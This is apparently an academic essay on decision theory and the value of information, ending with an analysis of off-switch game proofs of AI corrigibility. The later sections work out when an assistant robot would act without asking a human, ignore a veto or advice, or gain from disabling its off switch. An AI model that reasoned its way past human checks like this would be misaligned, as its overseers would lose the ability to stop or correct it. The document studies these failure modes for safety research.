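| Naive | Yes | L2, having planned to keep L1 | 0 on ticket 1, 2,000 on tickets 2–11, 1,000 on the rest |
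| Backward induction | No, it pays 5 | L1, without knowing the range | 995 on every ticket |
| Machina's | Yes | L1, because the other 89 tickets still count | 1,000 on every ticket |
| McClennen's | Yes | L1, because that was the plan | 1,000 on every ticket |

McClennen's case for his agent is partly practical. It gets for nothing what the agent using backward induction has to buy.

The standard objection is that such an agent acts against its present preferences. If its decisions began after it heard the range, it would value the gamble on L2 at about 1,653 and L1 at 1,000. By that measure, it gives up 653 to keep to a plan meant to balance risks across tickets it now knows it does not hold. A second agent with the same attitude to risk, which started with L3 and L4, would face the same two options after the same news and would take the gamble, though the two agents differ only in what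 they would have won on tickets that neither holds.

How serious this charge is depends on what counts as a present preference. Machina's agent can deny the charge, since it prefers L1 after hearing the range as much as it did before. The 653 measures what it would prefer if the other tickets had never existed, and treating this as its real preference assumes separability. The charge is harder for McClennen's agent to answer if it is tempted by the gamble and resists. It needs a reason to stick to the plan after the plan has served its purpose, and it isn't obvious that the better overall results of agents with this disposition give it one at the moment of choice.

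However, the critics cannot simply insist on separability. Under the usual way of updating, separability and dynamic consistency together amount to the sure-thing principle, so critics who start from both are assuming the principle that Allais's defenders deny.

### Dominated strategies and larger decisions

The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in "Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle" (2015) that risk-weighted agents face two further problems. One is that, over a series of choices, they can follow a strategy that does worse than another in every possible state. In the second row of the table, the agent pays 5 and ends up with 995 whatever its ticket. It could have listened for free and kept L1, which pays 1,000 whatever its ticket. This objection does not depend on how anyone weights the outcomes, unlike an objection based on averages.

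The agent can answer that it would switch after hearing the range, so its real alternative to 995 is L2, which does not dominate 995 because it pays nothing on ticket 1. This is correct, but the obstacle is the agent's own later choice. An expected-utility maximiser with stable utilities that updates by conditionalisation never needs to protect itself from its own later choices in this way.

Briggs's second objection is that these agents lose a useful way of simplifying decisions. If an agent violates the sure-thing principle, its preference between two acts can depend on what happens in states where both acts have the same consequences. Suppose L1 and L2 pay the same amount as each other on tickets 12 to 100. An expected-utility maximiser does not need to know that amount to choose between them. An agent with r(x) = x² prefers L1 if the amount is between about 444 and 1,056, and L2 if it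 is lower or higher. It therefore has to find out what those 89 tickets pay, even though its choice makes no difference to what it would win on them.

LaValle had made a similar point about long decision trees. People usually cut a tree short and assign a single value to everything beyond the cut. If the Allais agent does this, it will value each branch separately and want to hear the range, although it dislikes the plan it would then carry out. LaValle concludes that an agent that violates independence should rank complete plans in advance, but that to trust its ranking it would need a tree showing its "complete views on all preference-relevant aspects of the future of the universe". An agent could reasonably settle for a less complete tree, as human beings always do, but it would have no guarantee that what the tree leaves out is irrelevant.

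Buchak replied to Briggs in the same year. She denied that the arguments show risk-weighted agents to be irrational, but granted that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory. She gave up the fourth claim, consistent with her defence of agents that avoid misleading evidence. For her, whether to look depends on how an agent ought to weigh a small chance of a bad outcome against a larger chance of a good one, and expected utility allows only one answer once the utilities are fixed. The simplicity that Briggs values is a reason to want the sure-thing principle to hold, but it doesn't show that rationality requires the principle.

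### Ambiguity and the value of commitment

The same argument took place over ambiguity, with less agreement about what the agent is doing. In *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue against the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational responses to unknown probabilities. They say that anyone who accepts this view must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, including aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. Their test of rationality is whether people would be embarrassed by their choices once they saw what their choices led to.

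An agent that keeps separability is averse to information, as when it pays not to hear whether the ball from Ellsberg's urn is yellow. An agent that gives up separability in order to keep its plans has trouble with sunk costs. The sunk-cost example, with its colours changed to match the earlier urn, uses 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A bet on red or black pays 10 if it wins. Before the draw, the agent may pay a fee that raises its payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. If the ball is not yellow, the agent then bets on red or black.

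Without the fee, the agent's best plan is to bet on red, which has a worst case of 10/3. With the fee, its best plan is to bet on black, because it then wins if the ball is black or yellow. That has a known probability of 2/3, so the plan is worth 20/3 minus the fee, and the agent will pay any fee below 10/3. Now suppose that the ball is not yellow. If the agent paid, it bets on black, and if it did not, it bets on red. Neither the fee nor the extra payoff on yellow can matter at this point, but the agent's bet still depends on whether it paid.

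Siniscalchi replies to both complaints in *Two out of three ain't bad*. The title refers to three properties that a theory of choice might have: the ability to represent every attitude to ambiguity, separability, and dynamic consistency. No theory can have all three, and he thinks a theorist may reasonably choose any two. He chooses the first two, so the agent in his theory foresees changes in its own preferences and plans around them.

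On this approach, he argues, the agent in Ellsberg's problem is not averse to information. Its two options differ both in what it will know and in which preferences it will use to make the final choice. It will in effect use its present preferences if it hears nothing, and its later ones if it listens. He compares the agent to someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or 0 to a certain 2. This person need not like risk, since someone whose utility is the square root of money would make the same choice for the higher average. To isolate an attitude to information, we would have to offer the agent complete plans that it is bound to carry out, and an agent that can commit to a plan never loses by listening.

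A second example separates the two effects. The prize is now worth 1, and the agent can bet either on "red or yellow" or on "black". Without information it takes the first bet, which is worth 1/3 in the worst case. Suppose it can hear whether the ball is yellow. The best plan is to bet on "red or yellow" if the ball is yellow and on "black" if it is not. This plan wins on all 60 black and yellow balls, so it is worth 2/3. But after hearing "not yellow", the agent will bet on "red or yellow", because there may be no black balls. It therefore makes the same bet whatever it hears, and the worst case is still 1/3. The information would be worth 1/3 if the agent could commit to the plan, but is worth nothing otherwise. Siniscalchi reports another case in which the lack of commitment cancels only part of the value, so an agent that cannot commit would still choose to listen.

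This describes the agent's behavior differently, but the agent still pays to stay ignorant, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that it has a good reason to want commitment. A smoker who throws away his cigarettes is protecting himself against an urge he did not choose. But a way of handling unknown probabilities is a tool for thinking, and an agent that dislikes the results can change it. They expect that people who could plan for every contingency would drop their ambiguity aversion once they saw the conflict it causes.

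Siniscalchi answers that theorists should study only the preferences that people keep after reflection. It is no use telling someone that their preferences are inconsistent over time if they have already seen the conflict and still hold both sets. He also sees no principled line between urges that an agent may guard against and urges that it should get rid of. He concludes that his opponents are presenting a taste for dynamic consistency as a standard of rationality.

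Siniscalchi is right that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument relies on dynamic consistency, and anyone who accepts both that and separability has already ruled out Ellsberg's choices. But his reply also assumes a disputed point. He starts from an agent whose preferences have survived reflection, while Al-Najjar and Weinstein predict that reflection would remove them. Neither side can establish whether many people would keep these preferences by analysing decision trees. Even if many did, that would show that the preferences are stable, but not that they are good. Siniscalchi himself requires more than stability, since he rejects naive choice because it can lead to strictly dominated choices. He can accept an agent that pays to avoid information only because he does not count "listen and keep to the plan" as one of its options.

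Siniscalchi partly agrees with his opponents about giving up separability, but he finds the sunk-cost example weak because the fee only determines which plan is best, and the agent's later bet would depend on its earlier choice even if the fee were zero. His own objection involves an urn with 30 red balls, at most 30 black ones and the rest yellow. The agent learns that the ball is not yellow and bets on red or black. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a rule for updating a set of priors so that the agent always wants to carry out its original plan. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red, and the rule keeps every prior. If yellow pays as much as a winning bet, a plan to bet on black is among the best, and to make the agent carry it out, the rule discards every prior except the one with equal numbers of red and black balls. The agent then acts as if it knew the probability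 of black in the second case but not in the first, although it has learned the same thing in both. Most economists regard ambiguity as a lack of information, so Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback of insisting on dynamic consistency. The objection does not apply to Machina's agent in the Allais case, where the probabilities are given.

### Permitting refusal without requiring it

Bradley and Steele approach the problem as a trilemma. Each of these claims is plausible, but they contradict one another:

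- Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
- An agent may rationally have incomplete preferences, which a set of probabilities can represent.
- Every plausible decision theory for such an agent sometimes allows it to pay to avoid free evidence.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to deny the second claim and require a single probability for everything. Bradley and Steele treat this as a last resort because they think evidence is often too thin to justify a precise number. Another is to redefine "free" so that evidence counts as free for an agent only if the agent, following its own decision theory, would never pay to avoid it. This removes the contradiction but makes the first claim trivial, since it would then be true of any theory. Bradley and Steele reject this redefinition because Good's definition already makes sense for many kinds of agents.

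They respond by weakening the first claim. Refusing free evidence may be permissible, but a theory should never require it. Their non-dominated-set rule meets this condition because it always permits learning, while maximin expected utility fails it. They therefore accept theories that drop the requirement to rank all options, and reject theories that keep the ranking but violate independence.

The weaker claim has a principled basis. If an agent ranks all its options, saying that it is never required to refuse free information is the same as saying that it never does better by refusing, so expected-utility maximisers satisfy both versions. The versions differ only when an agent cannot compare some options. But someone convinced that paying to stay ignorant is always irrational will not be satisfied with a theory that permits it, and may prefer to give up the second claim, as Al-Najjar and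 Weinstein in effect do. Bradley and Steele concede that it is hard to see how money spent on avoiding free evidence could be well spent, and that a sensible person would ignore evidence that did not help. Their best reply is that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities does better, which should persuade only those who already accept such sets.

Buchak can't use this way out either, because her agent ranks every option, so her theory permits only refusal in the Allais case. To satisfy even the weaker requirement, she would have to let the agent keep to its plan after hearing the range, or treat some of its attitudes to risk as unsettled, so that it no longer preferred ignorance to hearing the range.

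## How do the off-switch proofs use the value of information?

An AI that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes to remove this incentive by having the AI aim at what a person wants while being unsure what that is. If the person decides to switch it off, that is evidence that it was about to do something she doesn't want.

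### The game and its theorem

A robot is considering an act whose value to a human is U. The human knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the robot. The robot aims to maximise her utility, but knows only how probable each value of U is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

| Robot's move | If the human would allow the act | If the human would switch the robot off |
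|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the act and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Waiting costs nothing, and the act is worth the same with or without permission. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected utility of waiting minus that of the better of the other two moves. Write π(U) for the probability that the human allows an act of value U, and E for the robot's expectation:

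Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that the human allows the act exactly when U is at least 0. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks U could be either above or below 0.

To prove this, we can split the act's expected utility into a gain and a loss. Let G be the probability that U is positive times its average value when it is positive. Let L be the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss when it is negative. Acting at once is worth G − L. Waiting is worth G, because the human allows every good act and stops every bad one. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting therefore beats acting by L and beats switching off by G, so:

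Δ = the smaller of G and L

Neither G nor L can be negative, and both are positive if both signs of U are possible.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant that can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses the same example but changes the range to −10 to 90.

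| | U from −40 to 60 | U from −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alice wants the hotel | 60% | 90% |
| Possible gain, G | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 |
| Possible loss, L | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Book at once (G − L) | 10 | 40 |
| Propose and wait (G) | 18 | 40.5 |
| Incentive to defer, Δ | 8 | 0.5 |

In the second case, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel and still does better by asking, but only by 0.5.

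The result depends on the robot being uncertain about U and on the human's decision responding to U. If she allowed the act with a fixed probability p, whatever its value, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving its switch working. A robot that is certain of U has nothing to learn from waiting. If it is sure that the hotel is worth 40 to Alice and sees any chance that she will refuse by mistake, it books without asking.

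In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from the people who oversee it. If the goal doesn't depend on those people's welfare, their power to intervene only puts the goal at risk, so, other things equal, the agent gains from anything that makes them less likely to intervene. Clark accepts that this incentive reverses for an agent that really is uncertain about its goal, if the off-switch game's conditions on its uncertainty and on human rationality hold.

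### A veto is not the same as advice

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". The analogy is exact if the human never makes mistakes. The robot then learns from her answer whether U is at least 0 or below 0, and these two possibilities form a partition. The robot can go ahead or do nothing. If it could hear her answer and then choose for itself, it would go ahead after "yes" and do nothing after "no", just as happens when she decides. Waiting is therefore worth the same as learning the sign of U before choosing, which by Good's inequality is at least as good as choosing now.

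But when the robot waits in this game, it also gives up the choice. The human's answer is a binding veto, meaning that it takes effect automatically and the robot cannot override it. Good's theorem concerns advice, which the agent is free to follow or ignore. His proof requires that the act that was best beforehand stay available, but a refusal under a binding veto can remove it.

The distinction has no effect while the human is always right. To show what happens when she is not, Neth supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with a small probability ε. She may lie or deceive herself, or Rob may mishear her. She then rejects a hotel she wants with probability ε, and approves one she doesn't want with the same probability. Waiting is now worth (1 − ε)G − εL, because Rob loses some good bookings and makes some bad ones. This is better than booking at once only if:

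ε < L / (G + L)

In the second hotel case, the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If Rob thinks Alice's answers are misleading more often than that, it books without asking. The limit is so low because the total value of the good bookings that a mistaken "no" could block is 81 times the total loss from the bad bookings that a correct "no" would prevent. In Russell's original case, the limit is 8/26, or about 31%, so Rob would still ask if it thought Alice's answers were misleading 30% of the time.

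At an error rate of 2%, Rob has four possible plans in the second case.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Book whatever Alice answers | 40 |
| Book only if she approves | 39.68 |
| Book only if she rejects | 0.32 |
| Never book | 0 |

A binding veto commits Rob to the second plan, which is worse than booking at once. Advice lets Rob choose any of the four plans, so asking for advice is worth 40, the same as not asking. Rob satisfies every condition of Good's theorem and has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's opinion, but it would ignore a refusal. If Alice says no, there is an 84% chance that she really doesn't want the hotel, but booking is still worth about 2.8 on average because Rob expects her to lose only 5 if she dislikes it and to gain 45 if she likes it.

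Good's theorem guarantees that an AI that maximises expected utility will always be willing to listen to human advice, though it may then ignore the advice. If the human input is a binding veto, the AI can't ignore it, so it may prefer not to ask. A working off switch requires the AI to accept such a veto, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that obeys every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the human wants and then does whatever looks best. It proves that the second robot never does worse on average than the first if its model of the human is correct, and that complete obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. In the hotel case with 2% errors, Rob gains 0.32 by ignoring Alice. But if the robot's model omits something the human cares about, the robot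 obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that follows every order.

### How much human error the result can survive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that their theorem needed a rational human. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They therefore also study a "noisily rational" human, who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She allows an act of value U with probability:

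π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to 0 she is almost always right, and when it is very large she answers at random. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and a correction is any answer that overrides the robot's own best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The first term is what it expects to gain because corrections depend on U. The robot still defers if it is uncertain enough, and the human responsive enough, for the first term to be larger.

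Whether Rob asks Alice depends on which mistakes she makes as well as how often she makes them. In Neth's example, Alice is as likely to reject a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. If her mistakes are noisily rational instead, Rob keeps asking in the second hotel case until β reaches about 6.6, where she answers wrongly about 8% of the time, compared with Neth's limit of 1.2%. Most of her mistakes then concern hotels she barely likes or dislikes, so they lose her little value. Lying and strategic behaviour need not follow this pattern, however, since people may have the most reason to mislead when a lot is at stake.

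Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption of a normal distribution and allow the robot to have any beliefs and the human to make any pattern of mistakes. They need only the chances that the human is right about good acts and about bad ones, and the robot's beliefs about the size of the gains and losses. The robot prefers waiting to acting if the losses the human would correctly prevent outweigh the gains the human would mistakenly block.

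A designer might try to protect the off switch by making the robot less sure of what the customer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a robot that treats its evidence about the customer's wishes as weaker than it is. Past a certain point, adding uncertainty kept raising the robot's incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced. That value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

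They also point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. Good's theorem gives the robot a reason to want the information, but not to get it from the person holding the switch. If Rob could learn just as much from Alice's past hotel reviews, reading them and choosing for itself would also be worth 18 in Russell's case, and Alice would have no veto. Where another source is available, the robot may even have an incentive to disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide.

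### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that the off-switch result depends on three strong assumptions: that the AI maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update by conditionalisation, and has perfect access to human preferences. He argues for dropping the first because designers may have good reasons to build AI systems that are cautious about risk or that use sets of probabilities. Such systems can refuse free information, so they may have no incentive to learn what people want.

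Against the second, he cites results on the difficulty of conditionalising. Even for a limited class of models, the problem is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem and many others with no known fast method. With continuous quantities, no algorithm can solve it in general. A real AI can at best approximate conditionalisation, and a sufficiently advanced one would presumably know this. As with Ann and the coin, any positive probability of updating wrongly makes the AI refuse information in some decision.

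The third assumption fails whenever people can send misleading signals. The 1.2% limit applies to one example, but for any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough that the act is good will go ahead without asking. Neth doubts that designers could solve this by building an AI that never suspects people of misleading it. Such an AI would be bad at any task that requires an accurate understanding of human psychology, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

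Neth accepts that an AI can sometimes reasonably overrule a person who is probably mistaken, as in the case of the toddler, if the AI's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to help because nobody knows how to specify human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

The error limit depends heavily on the robot's prior. Suppose an act is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it ends in disaster. A robot that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 200 will wait for permission unless it thinks the human errs more than about 33% of the time. If it puts the chance at 1 in 10,000, the limit falls to about 1%. The more a robot underestimates a danger, the less inclined it is to accept a human check, even though it needs one more.

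Neth presents this as a dilemma for what Russell calls "provably beneficial" AI. An interesting proof needs strong assumptions that real AI systems may not satisfy, and little can be proved from weaker assumptions that cover more systems. He allows that intermediate assumptions might do better, but thinks we know too little about future AI systems to be confident of finding them.

The dilemma is a convincing objection to a guarantee of deference, but it is weaker as a prediction, because examples in which deference fails don't show how often it would fail in practice. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible and that misleading signals are common, so defenders of the approach need to argue that failures would be rare. The work on human error suggests that this argument would have to include an estimate of how often people are wrong when it matters, and some assurance that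 the AI does not greatly underestimate the chance of serious harm.

### When the robot knows things that the human does not

Deference can fail even if the AI maximises expected utility and the human is perfectly rational. In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so each side may have information the other lacks. Both still want the same outcome, and asking is still free.

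In their main example, an AI has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code is legacy, written for 1.0, or modern, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
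| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the question. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average over both versions is 1. The two can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Her answers stay the same, but the AI now gains the 3 from running legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have refused. The average rises to 7/4, the best they can achieve without talking to each other. If the AI could tell her the type of code, she could always make the right decision, the average would be 2, and the AI could always wait.

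Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is among the best policies if the AI's observations add nothing to the human's. This result covers the original off-switch game. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the AI's, never waiting is among the best policies.

The AI does not always wait more often as the human learns more. A second version of the example has three operating systems (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code (A and B).

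| Value of running the code | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the AI always to ask and for her to agree only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the best policy gives an average of 4/3, but the AI now runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. Her extra information improves the pair's result, as a two-player version of the value-of-information theorem guarantees if both play optimally. But a higher payoff can come with less deference, and here the AI gives her fewer chances to stop it.

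These policies require the human and the AI to coordinate well. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which poor coordination leaves a danger unreported. A warehouse robot can fetch an item or first ask its operator, with a penalty of 100 for asking. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way, which makes fetching the item worth −840 to her. With a sound bracket, it would be worth 430. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is faulty, so she values fetching the item at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she treats a question as routine, she will let the robot continue. The robot foresees this, so it gains nothing by asking and goes ahead with a grasp it knows is hazardous. If they both understood that the robot asks only when the bracket is faulty, she would stop it, and asking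 would raise their joint expected utility by 96. Removing the penalty would not be enough, because an operator who learns nothing from the question would still give the same answer.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking deference above success at the task, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it. This ranking is meant to avoid the effects that Garber and colleagues found, no matter how information is divided between the human and the AI. It gives the AI a reason to wait that does not depend on what the AI expects to learn.

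## Would an AI outside expected utility still wait for a human?

Neth argues that an AI built to be cautious about risk, or about unknown probabilities, may refuse information and therefore refuse to let a person decide. In the off-switch game, whether it refuses depends on what the person knows, how often she makes mistakes, and whether the AI has to obey her. If she knows what the act is worth and never makes mistakes, an AI that doesn't maximize expected utility can still have good reason to ask her.

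### A human who is never wrong

Rob, the assistant from the hotel example, can book at once, do nothing or ask Alice. Suppose Alice knows what the hotel is worth to her and always answers correctly. Two possible values are enough to show the pattern.

| | Hotel worth 30 to Alice | Hotel worth −20 to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 30 | −20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 30 | 0 |

Asking always gives the larger of U and 0, so in every state it does at least as well as both booking and doing nothing. It therefore statewise dominates both. A robot that respects dominance will never rank asking below either of them, however it weights the outcomes, and it doesn't need probabilities to make the comparison. Risk-weighted and maximin robots both respect dominance.

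Giving up expected utility does not by itself break the first part of Theorem 1, which says that waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Robots with other decision rules do refuse some free information, but they have no reason to refuse Alice's answer in the original game. They would refuse it only if something else also changed, such as Alice's accuracy.

The same argument deals with Neth's worry about updating, as long as Alice's answer is a binding veto. Rob then makes no choice after she answers, so it doesn't matter whether Rob would have updated correctly. If her answer is only advice, the worry still applies, because Rob might misread a refusal and book anyway.

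Schlee's result on perfect information rests on the same state-by-state comparison. Alice's answer gives Rob less than perfect information, since he cannot learn from a "yes" whether the hotel is worth 1 or 60 to her. But he is choosing between only two acts, and her answer gives him the sign of U, which is enough to know which act is better. If Rob could also book a second hotel, asking about the first would not dominate booking the second, which Alice might like more, but asking about the second would. For any act Rob might take without permission, he can make a proposal that does at least as well in every state.

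Some decision rules violate dominance. One example is the rule that values a gamble at its average minus half its variance. If U is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, asking has an average of 18 and a variance of 396. A robot with this rule therefore values asking at −180 and would rather do nothing, which it values at 0.

By the second part of Theorem 1, the robot strictly prefers to wait if U could have either sign. This requires a stronger kind of dominance, under which an option that is never worse and has some chance of being better must rank higher. In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) shows that risk-weighted expected utility has this property but that classic maximin, which looks only at an act's worst possible outcome, lacks it. Asking Alice and switching off both have a worst outcome of 0, so a classic maximin robot is indifferent between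 them, even if Alice would probably love the hotel. Easwaran modifies the risk-weighted rule to give the worst outcome infinite weight while still counting improvements elsewhere, and a robot that used this version would ask.

Maximin expected utility, which compares averages, does better than classic maximin. If the set of priors is finite and every prior gives some probability to both positive and negative U, the robot strictly prefers to ask. Under each prior, asking is worth more than booking or doing nothing, so the lowest value of asking is also higher than the lowest value of either alternative.

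### When the human is also unsure

Asking is dominant only if Alice knows how the act will turn out. If she can only judge whether it is a good gamble, she may approve an act that goes badly or stop one that would have gone well. In those states, asking does worse than one of the alternatives.

Rob may then bypass Alice even if they agree about everything. In an invented example, they have the same values and probabilities, and both use risk-weighted expected utility with r(x) = x². Rob can buy some shares for Alice. The market has a ½ probability of being strong, in which case the shares gain 10. If it is weak, they are equally likely to gain 2 or lose 1. By the time Alice answers, she will know whether the market is strong or weak, but if it is weak, she won't know whether the shares will rise.

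If the market is weak, Alice values the purchase at:

−1 + 0.5² × 3 = −0.25

She will therefore refuse. Asking amounts to a ½ chance of 10 and otherwise nothing, which Rob values at 0.5² × 10 = 2.5. Buying without asking has three possible outcomes, and Rob values it at:

−1 + 0.75² × 3 + 0.5² × 8 ≈ 2.69

So Rob buys without asking. Alice would agree with this decision before she knew anything about the market. Once she learned that the market was weak, she would want to stop the purchase, but Rob would already have made it. She is in the same position as the later self in Wakker's tree, whose choice the agent foresees and avoids.

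Garber and colleagues proved that always waiting is among the best policies if the AI knows nothing that the human doesn't. Rob knows nothing that Alice doesn't, yet it prefers not to wait. Their result concerns pairs of policies, one for each player, judged in advance. Judged that way, waiting would do as well as not waiting if Alice adopted the policy of always saying yes. But she would abandon this policy on learning that the market was weak. Expected-utility maximisers who share a goal and prior probabilities don't have this problem, because each will want to carry out their part of the best pair of policies when the time comes.

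If Alice maximised expected utility, she would approve the purchase in either market, and Rob would lose nothing by asking her. More generally, a robot with r(x) = x² never prefers acting to asking someone who maximises expected utility, makes no mistakes, starts from the same probabilities and knows at least as much as the robot. Such a person vetoes an act only when its average value, given what she knows, is below 0. Her veto then replaces a gamble with a certain 0, which the cautious robot prefers because it has a higher average and no spread.

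The cautious robot may still prefer switching itself off to asking Alice. Suppose a plan loses 1,000 if she holds ticket 1 of a hundred, gains 1,000 if she holds one of tickets 2 to 11, and otherwise changes nothing. Alice will know only whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, she will approve the plan, because the average gain is about 818. The robot values asking her at −9.9, by the same calculation as in the Allais case. Switching itself off is worth 0, so it does that instead.

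### A veto from a human who makes mistakes

Suppose again that Alice knows what she wants, but that her answer is wrong with probability e, whatever the hotel is worth to her. Rob must obey her answer. Neth gives no figures for a risk-weighted robot here, but we can work them out for his two hotel cases.

U can take any value in a range, so the sum in the risk-weighted formula becomes an integral. Easwaran sets out the continuous version. Start from the worst utility, and at each level y above it, add the weighted chance of getting at least y:

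value = worst utility + ∫ r(chance of at least y) dy

In the case where U is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, the chance that booking is worth at least y is (90 − y)/100. With r(x) = x², booking at once is worth:

−10 + ∫ from −10 to 90 of ((90 − y)/100)² dy = −10 + 33.3 = 23.3

If Alice never makes a mistake, asking can't lead to anything below 0, so the integral starts there:

∫ from 0 to 90 of ((90 − y)/100)² dy = 24.3

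With mistakes, there are two changes. Alice approves some hotels that she dislikes, which brings back a small chance of a loss. She also rejects some that she likes, which multiplies the chance of every gain by 1 − e. Asking is then worth:

−10 + ∫ from −10 to 0 of (1 − e(y + 10)/100)² dy + (1 − e)² × 24.3

This simplifies to 24.3(1 − e)² − e + e²/30, which falls to 23.3, the value of booking, when e is about 2.0%. The cautious robot stops asking at that error rate, whereas the expected-utility robot stops at 1.2%. If Alice gives the wrong answer 1.5% of the time, the cautious robot still asks, but the expected-utility robot books without permission.

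In the other case, where U runs from −40 to 60, the cautious robot values booking at −40 + 33.3 = −6.7. It would therefore rather do nothing than book, and it compares asking with 0. The same calculation gives asking a value of:

7.2(1 − e)² − 16e + 2.13e²

This reaches 0 when e is about 26%, compared with a limit of 31% for the expected-utility robot, so caution here makes Rob stop asking at a lower value of e. Once they stop asking, the expected-utility robot books the hotel and the cautious one does not.

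The table adds a risk-seeking robot, with r(x) = √x, and a mildly cautious one. Each figure is the highest error rate at which the robot still asks.

| r(x) | U from −10 to 90 | U from −40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| √x (seeks risk) | 0.9%, then books | 21%, then books |
| x (expected utility) | 1.2%, then books | 31%, then books |
| x^1.5 (mildly cautious) | 1.6%, then books | 42%, then books or does nothing |
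| x² (cautious) | 2.0%, then books | 26%, then does nothing |

In the first column of limits, more caution always means more asking. In the second, the limit rises to 42% and then falls. The only change Alice's answer can make, right or wrong, is to replace U with 0. The possible gains and losses from asking are therefore always smaller than those from booking and larger than those from doing nothing. As Rob becomes more cautious, asking looks better compared with booking and worse compared with doing nothing. Which effect matters depends on what Rob would do if it couldn't ask. With U from −40 to 60, Rob values booking at exactly 0 when r(x) = x^1.5. At lower powers it would book, so extra caution makes it ask more, while at higher powers it would do nothing, so extra caution makes it ask less. With U from −10 to 90, the reversal would happen only above x⁹.

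An extremely cautious Rob has no reason to ask Alice if there is any chance she will wrongly approve a hotel, because the worst outcome of asking is then a hotel she hates. Under both classic maximin and Easwaran's rule with infinite weight on the worst outcome, Rob should do nothing, even if her error rate is one in a billion.

For someone worried about unauthorised action, the cautious robot is an improvement in both hotel cases, because it does nothing instead of acting without permission. But it is less useful, and the game may make inaction look safer than it is by giving it a guaranteed value of 0. Garber and colleagues' model lets the value of switching off vary with the state, as it would for a machine in the middle of an operation. A cautious robot might then prefer to carry on.

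### When the human only advises

If Rob only asks Alice for advice, it still has to choose after hearing her answer, and a robot that violates independence may then prefer a different action than it did before asking. Neth notes in a footnote that Rob may refuse to give Alice a veto because she could be wrong, but may refuse her advice because the information has negative value.

For example, suppose that U in the hotel case ranges from −10 to 90 and Alice's answer is wrong 5% of the time. If she says no, there is a 32% chance that she actually wants the hotel. The expected-utility robot then values booking at 11.1 and ignores her, while the cautious robot values it at −2.2 and obeys.

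In advance, though, the cautious robot would prefer not to obey. It values the plan of booking only if Alice approves at 21.9, and booking regardless at 23.3. It foresees that a "no" would stop it, so it books without asking and would give up as much as about 1.5 in value to avoid hearing her opinion. Buchak's diagnosis fits this case, because a mistaken "no" would deprive Alice of a hotel she may value at up to 90, and for this robot the losses that a correct "no" would prevent do not make up for that risk.

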